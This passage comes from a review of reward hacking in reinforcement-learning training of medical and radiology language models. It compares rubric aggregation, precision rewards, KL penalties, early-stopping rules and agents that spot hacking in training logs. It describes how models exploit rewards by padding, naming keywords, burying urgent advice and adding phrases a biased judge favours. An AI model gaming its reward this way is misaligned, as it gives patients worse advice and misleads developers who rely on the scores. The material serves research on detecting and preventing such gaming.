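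On held-out conversations from the training collection, precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899 and recall from 0.646 to 0.692. On ACI-Bench, which was not used in training, precision rose from 0.886 to 0.908 and recall from 0.652 to 0.697. But the model was trained on these same scores. When GPT-5 compared notes for ACI-Bench, it preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity but was almost evenly split on factuality. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists factuality among GPT-5's preferences.

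The team also tried a gate that sets the reward to zero when F1 is below 0.6. With the gate, the model reached an F1 of 0.780 after two epochs, compared with 0.782 after three epochs without it. The team concludes that the gate speeds up training but does not report the ungated model's score after two epochs. The untrained model already averaged 0.73, so the gate may seldom have applied.

The method weights every claim equally, so missing a drug allergy lowers the score as much as missing the day a cough began. By the F1/2 rule, when F1 is 0.78, adding a claim with a 40% chance of being right also raises the expected score, which is a low standard for a medical record.

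### Asking whether each sentence is needed

Rubrics mostly reward recall, because nearly all their weight is on things an answer should include. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds precision through a reward called FORK, which splits an answer into units of about one sentence. For every criterion the answer meets, a grader finds the units that contribute and divides one credit equally among them. If two sentences both tell the patient to call an ambulance, each gets half a credit for that criterion. The grader then sets a threshold for the answer, and units with too little credit count as unnecessary. It separately judges whether each unit is factually correct. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, and the reward is F_β, which combines this precision with rubric coverage as recall.

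They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model as Mahmoud and colleagues on the same number of medical prompts from the same collection. GPT-5.4 scored the results. The last column gives the share of prompts on which GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Mean length (characters) | Preferred to original |
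|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Coverage with more weight on absence criteria | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Neither of the two modified rubrics solved the problem. One added criteria requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. It barely helped, probably because a long answer fails such all-or-nothing criteria anyway. The other put more weight on avoiding unwanted content, the experiment that Mahmoud and colleagues had left for future work. Its failure suggests that the balance of the criteria was not the main cause. Counting errors and padding sentence by sentence worked much better.

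With β = 1, FORK's recall was 3.2 points lower than with ordinary rubric training. Raising β to 1.25 restored recall to 35.8 and lowered precision to 49.0. When the team tried a simple average of precision and recall, precision rose to 55.3 and recall fell to 26.2, as the model offset its lower coverage of the rubric with high precision. F1 prevents this compensation in the invented example.

Higher precision did not make answers more accurate than before training. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.4 rated the original model 4.90 for factual correctness, the model trained on coverage 3.77 and the FORK model 4.81. FORK prevented most of the loss in correctness that rubric training would otherwise have caused, while completeness still rose from 4.83 to 5.73. The abstract understates the improvement over ordinary rubric training. It gives that method's win rate as 10.6%, but the results table assigns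 this figure to a different method and gives ordinary training 3.1%.

FORK also discourages useful content that the rubric's author did not think of. A correct warning about a drug interaction earns no credit if no criterion asks for it, so it counts as unnecessary and lowers precision. The grader is also unreliable at judging necessity. When it was asked directly whether units were necessary, its answers had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority view of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. The credit system works better than asking directly, but no doctor checked which sentences the model learned to leave out as a result.

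### A dial between missed and invented findings

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, let the user choose the balance. Their clinical reward uses CheXbert labels:

R = λ × precision + (1 − λ) × recall

For each training example, they drew λ at random between 0 and 1 and also gave it to the model as an input. A hospital could then set λ low for screening and high for confirming a diagnosis, without retraining. As intended, raising λ increased precision and lowered recall on MIMIC-CXR. F1 was highest at λ = 0.3, where precision was 0.505 and recall was 0.656.

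With the same group-based training but only text-overlap rewards, precision was 0.546 and recall 0.396. For every 100 positive labels in the reference reports, that version found about 40 and added 33 false ones. The version with the clinical reward found about 66 and added 64 false ones, which is 26 more correct labels and 31 more false ones. This may be acceptable in screening but would be a poor trade-off where each false finding leads to another scan.

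A weighted sum can still favour extreme reports. At λ = 0.3, the report listing 25 conditions in the invented example would score 0.76, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary report. The trained model did not go nearly that far, perhaps because text overlap made up a tenth of its reward. The training method also affected the result. Training with the clinical reward but without comparing reports in groups gave a precision of 0.590 and a recall of only 0.330.

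The team used CheXbert labels both to train the model and to measure its clinical accuracy, and no radiologist read the reports. In one example from the paper, the model correctly reports overinflated lungs but omits the emphysema, which CheXbert has no label for. The team also had to delete repeated sentences from the finished reports. The 2019 system needed the same clean-up, since repeating a finding changes neither label precision nor label recall.

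### Right answers without the right evidence

A model can also give a correct answer without the reasoning that would make it trustworthy. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied multiple-choice medical questions where the reward depended on the final answer. Models sometimes put the answer in the space meant for reasoning, or reasoned outside that space. Penalties for both cut the rate of such responses from 23% to 5% in a small Qwen model. In a small Llama model, the rate fell from 11% to 6% on familiar questions but rose from 32% to 36% on a different test set. The study used 200 questions per test set and counted these responses with the same kind of automatic check that the penalties used, so the count would also have missed any responses that the penalties missed.

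In radiology, the missing evidence may be the location of a finding. Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to draw a box around each region of the chest and describe it before writing the report. When they rewarded only the descriptions, using RadGraph F1, the model attached correct findings to the wrong regions and scored lower than with no reward. When they rewarded only the boxes, it placed them well but duplicated findings.

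Their solution is a gate that gives credit for a description only if the box is roughly right. The intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover, must exceed 0.25. This threshold is lenient, because two boxes of equal size at the same height pass if they share more than 40% of their width. The gate still loses some factual feedback, because a model that recognises an effusion but draws a poor box gets no credit for recognising it.

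## Why can a high total score hide a serious clinical failure?

When a reward adds up the scores on a rubric's criteria, an answer that fails the most important criterion can make up the lost points on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this compensation is the main reason rubric training damages medical models.

Take an invented example. A man writes that his right arm has suddenly gone weak and his speech is slurred, which are signs of a stroke. Two answers score as follows:

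| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 8 | Met | Not met |
| Asks him to note when the symptoms began | 4 | Met | Met |
| Explains possible causes | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Describes the tests a hospital may run | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Lists risk factors for stroke | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 12/21 = 0.57 | 13/21 = 0.62 |

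The long answer never mentions the ambulance, yet it gets the higher reward.

An answer that met all five criteria would outscore both, but the argument is about which points are easiest to earn. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, its expected reward is Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ. Raising pᵢ therefore increases the expected reward at a fixed rate, wᵢ / Σwᵢ, however hard the criterion is and whatever else the answer gets wrong. Recognising an emergency takes clinical judgement that a small model may lack, while almost any model can list risk factors. The team presents this as an argument about the reward, not a proof of what GRPO will learn.

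### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

To test it, the team trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, whose rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues also used. The team then scored the model on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each individual conversation. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on for judging whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from a different family, graded both.

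Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

Training used RubricHub's criteria rather than HealthBench's, which physicians wrote, so the paper slightly overstates the case when it calls coverage the proxy that training optimises. The model therefore learned to include more of what doctors wanted, while its answers became much less suitable for the people asking.

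The trained model's answers also became about four times as long, averaging 11,700 characters. In one emergency, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. Another user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The model's 10,890-character answer failed both of the physicians' criteria that apply to this message. The first requires the answer to recommend care with enough urgency, without surrounding the referral with text that could distract the parent from seeking help. The second requires it to ask for the missing details that decide whether this is an emergency, or to give advice for each likely situation.

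A long answer about a fever may include the referral, but a worried parent has to search for it. This failure differs a little from the stroke example, where the vital advice was missing.

### Editing answers before any training

The team also measured what the reward encourages without training a model on it. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward, which ranges from 0 to 100, changed.

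Naming a relevant medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. For comparison, a paraphrase with the same meaning raised it by 1.1. An answer could therefore omit its most important advice, name one relevant medical item and still score about six points higher. The largest gain, 22.7 points, came in a related test from adding correct material that nobody had asked for.

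### Which changes restored appropriateness?

The team retrained the 4-billion-parameter model with one thing changed at a time. Apart from the untrained model, each row averages three runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
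| Sum, with critical criteria worth more | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a KL penalty of 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped. The team concludes that length is not the cause, but the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this test doesn't rule out an effect of length.

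A KL penalty of 0.04 restored most of the appropriateness but kept only a third of the gain in coverage. Weaker penalties of 0.005 and 0.01 reduced coverage without improving appropriateness much. This fits Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that a KL penalty mostly has the same effect as stopping training early.

Another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, gave much lower marks but also recorded a fall in appropriateness, from 33.7 to 14.4. When the judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

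The team also used supervised fine-tuning, training the model to imitate answers released with RubricHub, each the best of six samples by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench coverage score was 35.1, about the same as ProRubric's. The rubric data is therefore not harmful in itself. Supervised fine-tuning did better on these two measures than any of the reinforcement learning methods, but it lowered the score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points. The comparison is imperfect because the answers covered several subjects besides medicine and their quality depended on the model that wrote them.

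Grouping the criteria without changing their wording, and having the judge decide whether each group was met as a whole, raised appropriateness by 8.9 points, about a third of the loss. Having the judge read the entire checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7 points.

### How ProRubric groups the criteria

ProRubric, the team's remedy, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and arranging tests. For group k, the reward is built from

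s̃ₖ = Π qᵢ and w̃ₖ = Σ |wᵢ|

R = Σ w̃ₖs̃ₖ / Σ w̃ₖ

Here qᵢ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, so a group earns no points if the answer fails any criterion in it. In the stroke example, suppose the ambulance and the time of onset form one group and the three background criteria form another. The short answer still scores 12/21, or 0.57. The long answer loses the four points for the time of onset and falls to 9/21, or 0.43.

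Grouping also changes how much the model gains from meeting an easy criterion. If the criteria are independent, the gain from raising pᵢ is the whole group's share of the reward multiplied by the probability that the other criteria in the group are all met. Under the sum, asking about the time of onset added 4/21, or 0.19, to the reward. In the group, it adds 0.11 if the model mentions the ambulance 20% of the time and 0.51 if the model mentions it 90% of the time.

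A product can only enforce what the criteria mention. ProRubric therefore rewrites each group of criteria as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. For example, one training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups, and the group about recognising an emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

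On the fever message, the ProRubric model wrote 5,277 characters and met both criteria. Overall, it scored 35.0 for coverage and 36.8 for appropriateness. Both scores were higher than with the weighted sum, but appropriateness was still 17.3 points below the untrained model's.

### Does compensation explain the loss?

The team attributes the remaining gap to the way ProRubric still adds group scores together, which lets a high score in one group make up for failure in another. In the car accident rubric, the emergency group is worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails it completely can still receive 75% of the reward.

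But the version with a single group cannot compensate across groups, and its appropriateness was almost exactly the same, at 36.9. Its weaker learning signal complicates the comparison. Even so, its answers averaged 9,600 characters, so something other than compensation between groups was encouraging long answers. A likely reason is that writing more still makes it easier to satisfy a group of thirty requirements.

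The reweighted run also casts doubt on the theory that the model skipped important advice mainly because it earned too few points. That run tripled the weight of critical criteria and set formatting and duplicate criteria to zero. If the original weights were roughly equal, the critical criteria went from about 14% of the total to 38%. In the stroke example, tripling the weight of the ambulance criterion would put the short answer far ahead. If the theory were right, appropriateness should have recovered at least somewhat in the experiment, but it did not improve at all.

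The all-or-nothing rule does not seem essential either. A version of ProRubric that gave each group partial credit on a four-level scale reached 36.3. The team therefore claims only that scoring criteria together helps, not that the strict product is the best way to do it.

A further difficulty is that these experiments change more than arithmetic. The judge does not mark each criterion and leave a program to multiply the results. It reads several criteria together and returns one verdict, so it may apply standards that the rubric never states. The editing test suggests that it does:

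| Edit to the untrained answer | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | Same criteria, one score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

According to the paper, no criterion in the checklist forbids a needless test. But when the judge gave a single overall score using the same checklist, it deducted 4.5 points for a needless test. The overall score may therefore work partly because it lets the judge apply criteria that the checklist lacks.

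Grouping removed the benefit of naming an item, as the theory predicts, but it did not create a large penalty for deleting the key advice. Perhaps most groups had already failed on some other criterion, so the deletion could not lower their scores further, or perhaps the answers repeated the advice elsewhere.

### The cost of all-or-nothing rewards

Strict grouping gives the model less to learn from. If a group has ten independent criteria and the model meets each one 80% of the time, it meets all ten only 11% of the time. All the sampled answers to a prompt are therefore more likely to get the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from these ties. With a single ProRubric group, ties occurred on 63–66% of prompts. For comparison, if every answer had a 5% chance of passing, all eight samples would fail 66% of the time.

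Dent (2026), in *HealthCraft*, applies an even stricter rule to simulated emergency-medicine tasks: failing any one safety-critical criterion sets the reward to zero. Models often met 10 of 11 criteria and scored nothing. On tasks with many steps, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 met roughly half the criteria but almost always missed a safety-critical one, so training on those tasks would seldom reward a nearly correct attempt more than a hopeless one. Dent did not train a model, and warns against using the reward for training as it stands. In a small pilot, models met criteria that required them to refrain from something 92.9% of the time, so a model could meet these criteria by doing very little.

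When eight answers tie, *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) divides them into four pairs and has a judge compare each pair in both orders. If the judge chooses the same answer both times, training reinforces that answer and discourages the other. This raised the score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, from 36.4 to 39.0 in a single training run.

Another is to reduce credit instead of removing it. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, map which criteria depend on others. Credit for explaining a treatment, for instance, might depend on choosing the right one. If the judge gives criterion i a probability pᵢ of being met, its adjusted value is

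qᵢ = pᵢ × Πⱼ [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

where the product covers the criteria it depends on. The setting λ is the share of credit that survives when a prerequisite fails, and it is 0.2 for a strong dependency. A criterion marked 0.9 whose only prerequisite is at 0.1 is therefore worth 0.25 instead of 0.9.

This is a cleaner test of aggregation because every version starts from the judge's separate marks and differs only in how it combines them. On 500 HealthBench conversations, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7 with the plain sum, 54.6 with a strict gate and 62.9 with the softer rule. In a sample of cases labelled by people, the strict gate kept only 23% of the credit that answers deserved where the prerequisites held, while the softer rule kept 65%. The method of combining marks can therefore matter a good deal on its own, but a stricter method can do harm. HealthBench's ordinary score is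 closer to coverage than to appropriateness, so the experiment does not show whether the softer rule would have prevented the collapse.

### How far to trust the judges

No doctor rated the answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but the paper did compare DeepSeek-V4-Pro's marks with physicians' existing marks on HealthBench. The model's agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a balanced F1 score, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. The gap was wider on criteria about the right level of complexity in an answer, where the model scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57.

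The size of the collapse depends heavily on the judge. Doubao-lite, from the same model family as the training judge, measured an 8.2-point fall in appropriateness instead of 28.1. For nearly half of the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite passed the trained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. That could mean the model had learned to write answers that score well with one family of judges, or that the families apply different standards for clear advice.

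The judges also disagree about whether ProRubric training is better than no training. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the ProRubric one in 33% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna in 80%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups, so it might have favoured them, although groups written by Doubao-lite gave a similar result.

### Subjects where the collapse was smaller or absent

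The team repeated the training in three other subjects and scored 200 prompts in each on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and practical writing.

Part of the difference may come from how easily a model can earn credit by mentioning an item. In medicine, naming an item was worth 32% as much as adding real but unrequested material. In dialogue it was worth 13%, and in writing and science it had no detectable value. Science criteria often require a derivation, which a keyword cannot provide. Grouping the science criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

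The team has no firm explanation for the improvement in writing. The science rubrics also had far fewer criteria than the others and included negative weights, so the team cannot separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's design. Even the losses are open to dispute, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judging without a rubric, chose the trained model's science answers in 262 of 300 pairs, apparently because it gave more weight to their completeness than to their length.

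### Bad arithmetic or missing criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues had offered a different explanation for the same reversal, that rubrics list what an answer should include but omit most of the ways it can go wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the most useful evidence for comparing the two explanations. In an extra experiment, the team added one criterion to every medical rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

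| Aggregation | Appropriateness with original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion recovered 8.2 points under the plain sum, nearly as much as the 8.9 recovered by grouping the original criteria. The two changes also worked together, and the best combination recovered almost two-thirds of the loss. Coverage did not decline. So both explanations appear partly right, and the paper's emphasis on aggregation understates the effect of the rubric's omissions.

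The exact figures deserve caution for two reasons. The added criterion has an advantage because it closely resembles the physicians' criteria used for the test. It also carried a large weight, a fifth of the total when ProRubric had four groups.

The criterion seems to work mainly by discouraging padding. The judge marked it unmet for 54% of the untrained model's answers. Adding rubric terms raised this share to 82%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%. Similarly, Ryu and colleagues earlier improved answers by penalising unnecessary sentences.

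Zhu and colleagues further support the idea that omissions matter. An ordinary rubric gives no credit for a missing point or a wrong one. The researchers kept the average but scored a correct point as +1, a missing one as 0 and a wrong one as −1. Correct points can still offset errors, because two correct points and one error have the same average as one correct point and two omissions. Even so, the change raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4, again in a single run.

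Lv and colleagues rewrote each criterion to state its own prerequisites and kept the plain sum, which raised the average over medical, writing and legal tests from 66.5 to 70.2. Their dependency rule reached 73.3, so better wording alone gave just over half of the total improvement. They also point out that no rule for combining criteria can account for a criterion that the rubric leaves out.

An audit in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) found that the largest category of rubric failures involved content that should not have been in the answer. Negative criteria caught only the errors their author had anticipated, so the paper recommends also checking whether the whole answer is correct. It also describes a medical rubric whose three criteria all restated one side of a contested treatment question, so a well-argued answer for the other side scored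 zero. Grouping those criteria would not have helped, because the answer failed all of them.

Some newer methods address both problems. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria against exploits and multiplies the ordinary score by the result of each, so failing any one reduces the reward to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit to an answer that fails an essential criterion, but it tests this on general image questions and as part of a larger system.

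In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train on one kind of criterion at a time, such as accuracy or completeness, instead of adding different kinds together. This raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 0.690 to 0.716. But the test used the same kind of criteria as the training, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that such a score can rise while the answers become less appropriate.

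## How can over-optimisation be detected and stopped during training?

The training reward often keeps rising while quality falls, so it does not reliably reveal over-optimisation. Developers have to watch other measures and restrain the policy, or stop the run when those measures get worse.

### What to watch

Most of the useful checks require few resources. At regular intervals, the policy generates reports for a fixed set of validation X-rays, and a program compares them with the reports the policy generated before reinforcement learning.

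| Measure | Failure it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score, plotted against the reward | The reward rises while the other score levels off or falls | Errors that both scores share |
| Report length | Dropped findings or padding | Errors that leave the length unchanged, such as "left" for "right" |
| Repeated sentences | Padding by copying | Padding by paraphrase |
| Share of reports with no abnormality | A retreat to safe, normal reports | The right number of normal reports, but for the wrong patients |
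| Contradictions within a report | Medical terms added without regard to the rest of the text | Reports that are consistent but false |
| Clinicians' review of a sample | Invented findings, wrong severity, false certainty | Rare failures |

The mean report length may stay the same even if a policy drops findings from abnormal reports and pads normal ones, so it helps to track the two groups separately.

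Developers who monitor only for the expected exploit can easily miss other problems. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes non-clinical experiments in which a strong judge checked a small share of the outputs that a weaker one had passed. These checks could suppress hacking, but the outputs also drifted in length. The drift was visible only in the output lengths and in separate held-out evaluations, not in the two main measures, hacking and correctness during training.

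Clinicians can recognise faults that nobody thought to count, but only in the reports they read. If a fault affects 2% of reports, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no examples. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of reports, a clinician would need to read about 300. Reading more of the reports that changed most since the last checkpoint would probably find faults faster, but clinicians could not use that sample directly to estimate how common the faults are.

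### When should a run stop?

A single fall in a held-out score may be noise, so *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping training after two consecutive falls and keeping the best earlier version of the model. In simulations, this rule stopped 99.3% of the runs that were hacking their reward and only 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off stopped 38.3% of the hacking runs and 24.7% of the healthy ones.

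The curves were artificial rather than from trained models, and the team had designed the hacking runs to peak and then decline, which is the pattern the rule is meant to detect. The simulations are more useful for showing how often to check. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with less than 1% when evaluating after every 30%.

Mahmoud and colleagues published HealthBench scores for every 50 training steps, which allow a small test of the rule on real runs. With the weak judge, the score was 29.3% at step 200, 29.1% at step 250 and 28.2% at step 300. The rule would have stopped the run at step 300 and kept the version from step 200, which was the best. With the strong judge, the score fell once, at step 400, and then recovered, so the run would have continued to the end.

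The choice of held-out score matters, however. The reference panel's score for the weak-judge run dipped at step 300, recovered at step 350 and then fell twice, so the same rule applied to that score would not have stopped the run until step 450.

### The self-internalization gap

Both of those scores and the exploitation rate need an outside judge at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised the self-internalization gap, a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. It compares how the policy answers when it can read the rubric and when it cannot, as in training.

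At each checkpoint, the policy receives 300 prompts with the rubric included and writes 10 answers to each. The same policy then calculates how probable those answers would be with and without the rubric. The gap is

Δ = (1 / NK) Σ [ℓ_prompt(oᵢⱼ) − ℓ_rubric(oᵢⱼ)]

Here N is the number of prompts, K is the number of answers per prompt, and oᵢⱼ is answer j to prompt i. The two ℓ terms are the average log probabilities per token without and with the rubric. If they are −1.1 and −0.8, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. The gap is normally negative, and −Δ estimates the KL divergence per token between the two ways of answering. As the policy learns to answer as if it had read the rubric, Δ rises towards zero.

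The comparison makes sense only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. The panel scored the untrained medical model at 0.75 when it could read the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. During training with the weak judge, the model's score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, so any narrowing of the gap was not caused by those answers getting worse.

In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both climb and then flatten often correlate highly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in every run. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so under the weak judges it never gave a signal to stop.

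Longer answers do not seem to explain the result. In the medical runs, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one. If length alone were closing the gap, the gap should have closed more under the weak judge, but it stalled there and kept closing under the strong judge.

Stopping at the right time made only a modest difference. When the team trained models of three sizes with the weak medical judge, the version with the highest training reward scored 0.45 to 1.81 percentage points below the best version, as graded by the panel. The version chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13 points below the best.

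The measure requires no outside judge, but the policy must generate 3,000 extra answers at each checkpoint and calculate the probability of each one twice. The team tested it only on Qwen2.5 models, with one training run per configuration. They did not test it on radiology reports, which usually have no rubric to put in the prompt. Using the reference report instead would let the policy copy it.

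It also cannot detect a bad rubric, because it measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric. Under the strong medical judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, yet judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

### Finding the start of hacking in training logs

Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a judge one deliberate bias at a time and used the resulting runs to test whether an AI agent could find when hacking began. Because they knew the size of the bonus for the biased feature, they could define the start objectively as the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

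The Reward Hacking Detection Agent is a language model that can read the training logs, run calculations and keep notes on suspected reward hacking. The logs contain the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, looks for a feature that has become more common, and then narrows down when it began to spread.

| Detector | Total distance from the reference start, six runs | Runs missed |
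|---|---|---|
| Detection agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 120 steps | 0 |
| General coding agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 198 steps | 0 |
| General coding agents (three Claude models) | 269–420 steps | 0 |
| Fixed monitor (Qwen3.5-plus) | 217 steps in the three runs it detected | 3 |

The detection agent was off by an average of 20 steps. Its entire advantage over the general agent using the same model came from one run, in which it was 16 steps late and the general agent was 104 steps late. The detection agent cost about five cents per run.

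The fixed monitor was given three answers from each of 16 checkpoints and judged each checkpoint separately. It missed only the three medical runs. A friendly closing phrase looks harmless in a single medical answer, and only a comparison across checkpoints shows that the policy has started adding it everywhere. Giving the monitor the scores as well did not help.

The agent was better at identifying when the change happened than what had changed. In a run that rewarded phrases such as "feel free", it described the exploit as increasing response length, even though its evidence included the phrase. A developer who relied on that description might add a length penalty and still leave the reward for those phrases in place.

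All six runs contained hacking, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Running it on the two settings in which the policy never exploited the bonus would have tested this. The agent also worked from complete logs after training. During a run, it would have to recognise an exploit without seeing the late answers, where it is most obvious. Real judges usually have several biases at once, a case the team left for future work.

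The team suggests a similar procedure for human reviewers. The reviewer finds a suspicious feature, counts it at widely spaced checkpoints, and then closely reads outputs from around the point where it becomes common. In radiology reports, the feature might be a repeated negative statement or the disappearance of words such as "possible".

### Why one KL weight is hard to choose

Restraints on the policy limit over-optimisation before anyone has detected it. The usual one is a KL penalty with a fixed weight β, which can be too weak or too strong. Training to completion on the raw reward with this penalty would multiply the probability of a report, relative to one that scored 0.1 lower, by e^(0.1/β). This factor is about 2.7 when β is 0.1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.01. The real effects differ because GRPO standardises the rewards and runs stop early, but the calculation shows how sensitive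 the result can be to β.

The factor is the same whether the extra 0.1 comes from reporting an effusion correctly or from exploiting the metric. Tightening the penalty therefore limits real improvements as well as exploits, and loosening it allows more of both.

The penalty was too loose in *Judging by the Rules* (2025), which concerns companies' statements on modern slavery. With the penalty weight β at 0.001, the policy repeatedly learned to write extremely long, poor answers that scored well. The paper recommends reporting β and testing several values. Even a weight of 0.01, ten times larger, did not stop RadVLM or Mahmoud and colleagues' models from learning to exploit their rewards. The weight of 0.04 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* was arguably too high, since it removed most of the gain in coverage.

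### Adjusting the penalty and returning to a saved version

Guo and colleagues designed REVA-PO, their method for training on BLEU-4, to avoid a single fixed weight. It gives each report its own β, based on the report's advantage A and on how uncertain the reference policy is while reading it. The uncertainty h is the average entropy of the reference policy's next-word predictions, rescaled so that it runs from 0 to 1 within each group of reports. On MIMIC-CXR, the weights are

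β = 0.05 + 0.05(1 − h) if A > 0

β = 0.10 + 0.02h if A < 0

When the reference policy is most uncertain about a report, the penalty has a weight of 0.05 if the report scores above average and 0.12 if it scores below average, compared with the standard 0.10. The policy can therefore move more freely towards unfamiliar reports that score well than towards those that score badly.

But the formula is based only on the reward, so an exploit that scores well also has a positive advantage and gets a weaker penalty. The rule therefore depends on a reward that is already hard to exploit.

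The second part of REVA-PO is a periodic reset. With a fixed reference policy, the penalty grows as the current policy moves away from the reference, and it can eventually dominate training. Some methods let the reference follow a moving average of the current policy, but Guo and colleagues point out that the reference would then absorb any exploit the policy had learned. Instead, they test the policy on validation data after each epoch and, every three epochs, reset both the policy and its reference to the best version so far.

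They removed these features one at a time:

| Version | BLEU-4 (the reward) | CheXpert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.118 | 0.474 | 0.220 |
| Full REVA-PO | 0.143 | 0.506 | 0.246 |
| Same KL weight for every report | 0.138 | 0.484 | 0.239 |
| No KL penalty | 0.132 | 0.463 | 0.235 |
| No resets | 0.134 | 0.481 | 0.241 |

Both features seem to help. Removing the individual weights lowered CheXpert F1 by 0.022, and removing the resets lowered it by 0.025. The individual weights increased the time per step by only 1.9%. However, the table gives a single result for each version, so both drops could be due to chance. If CheXpert F1 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.010, the largest value that *SDR* found for the similar CheXbert score, two single runs would have to differ by about 0.028 to rule out chance with reasonable confidence.

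Without a KL penalty, BLEU-4 still rose but CheXpert F1 ended slightly below its starting value. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, although the fall is small enough to be chance. This run collapsed early, so its scores presumably come from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. The run without resets collapsed at about step 6,000.

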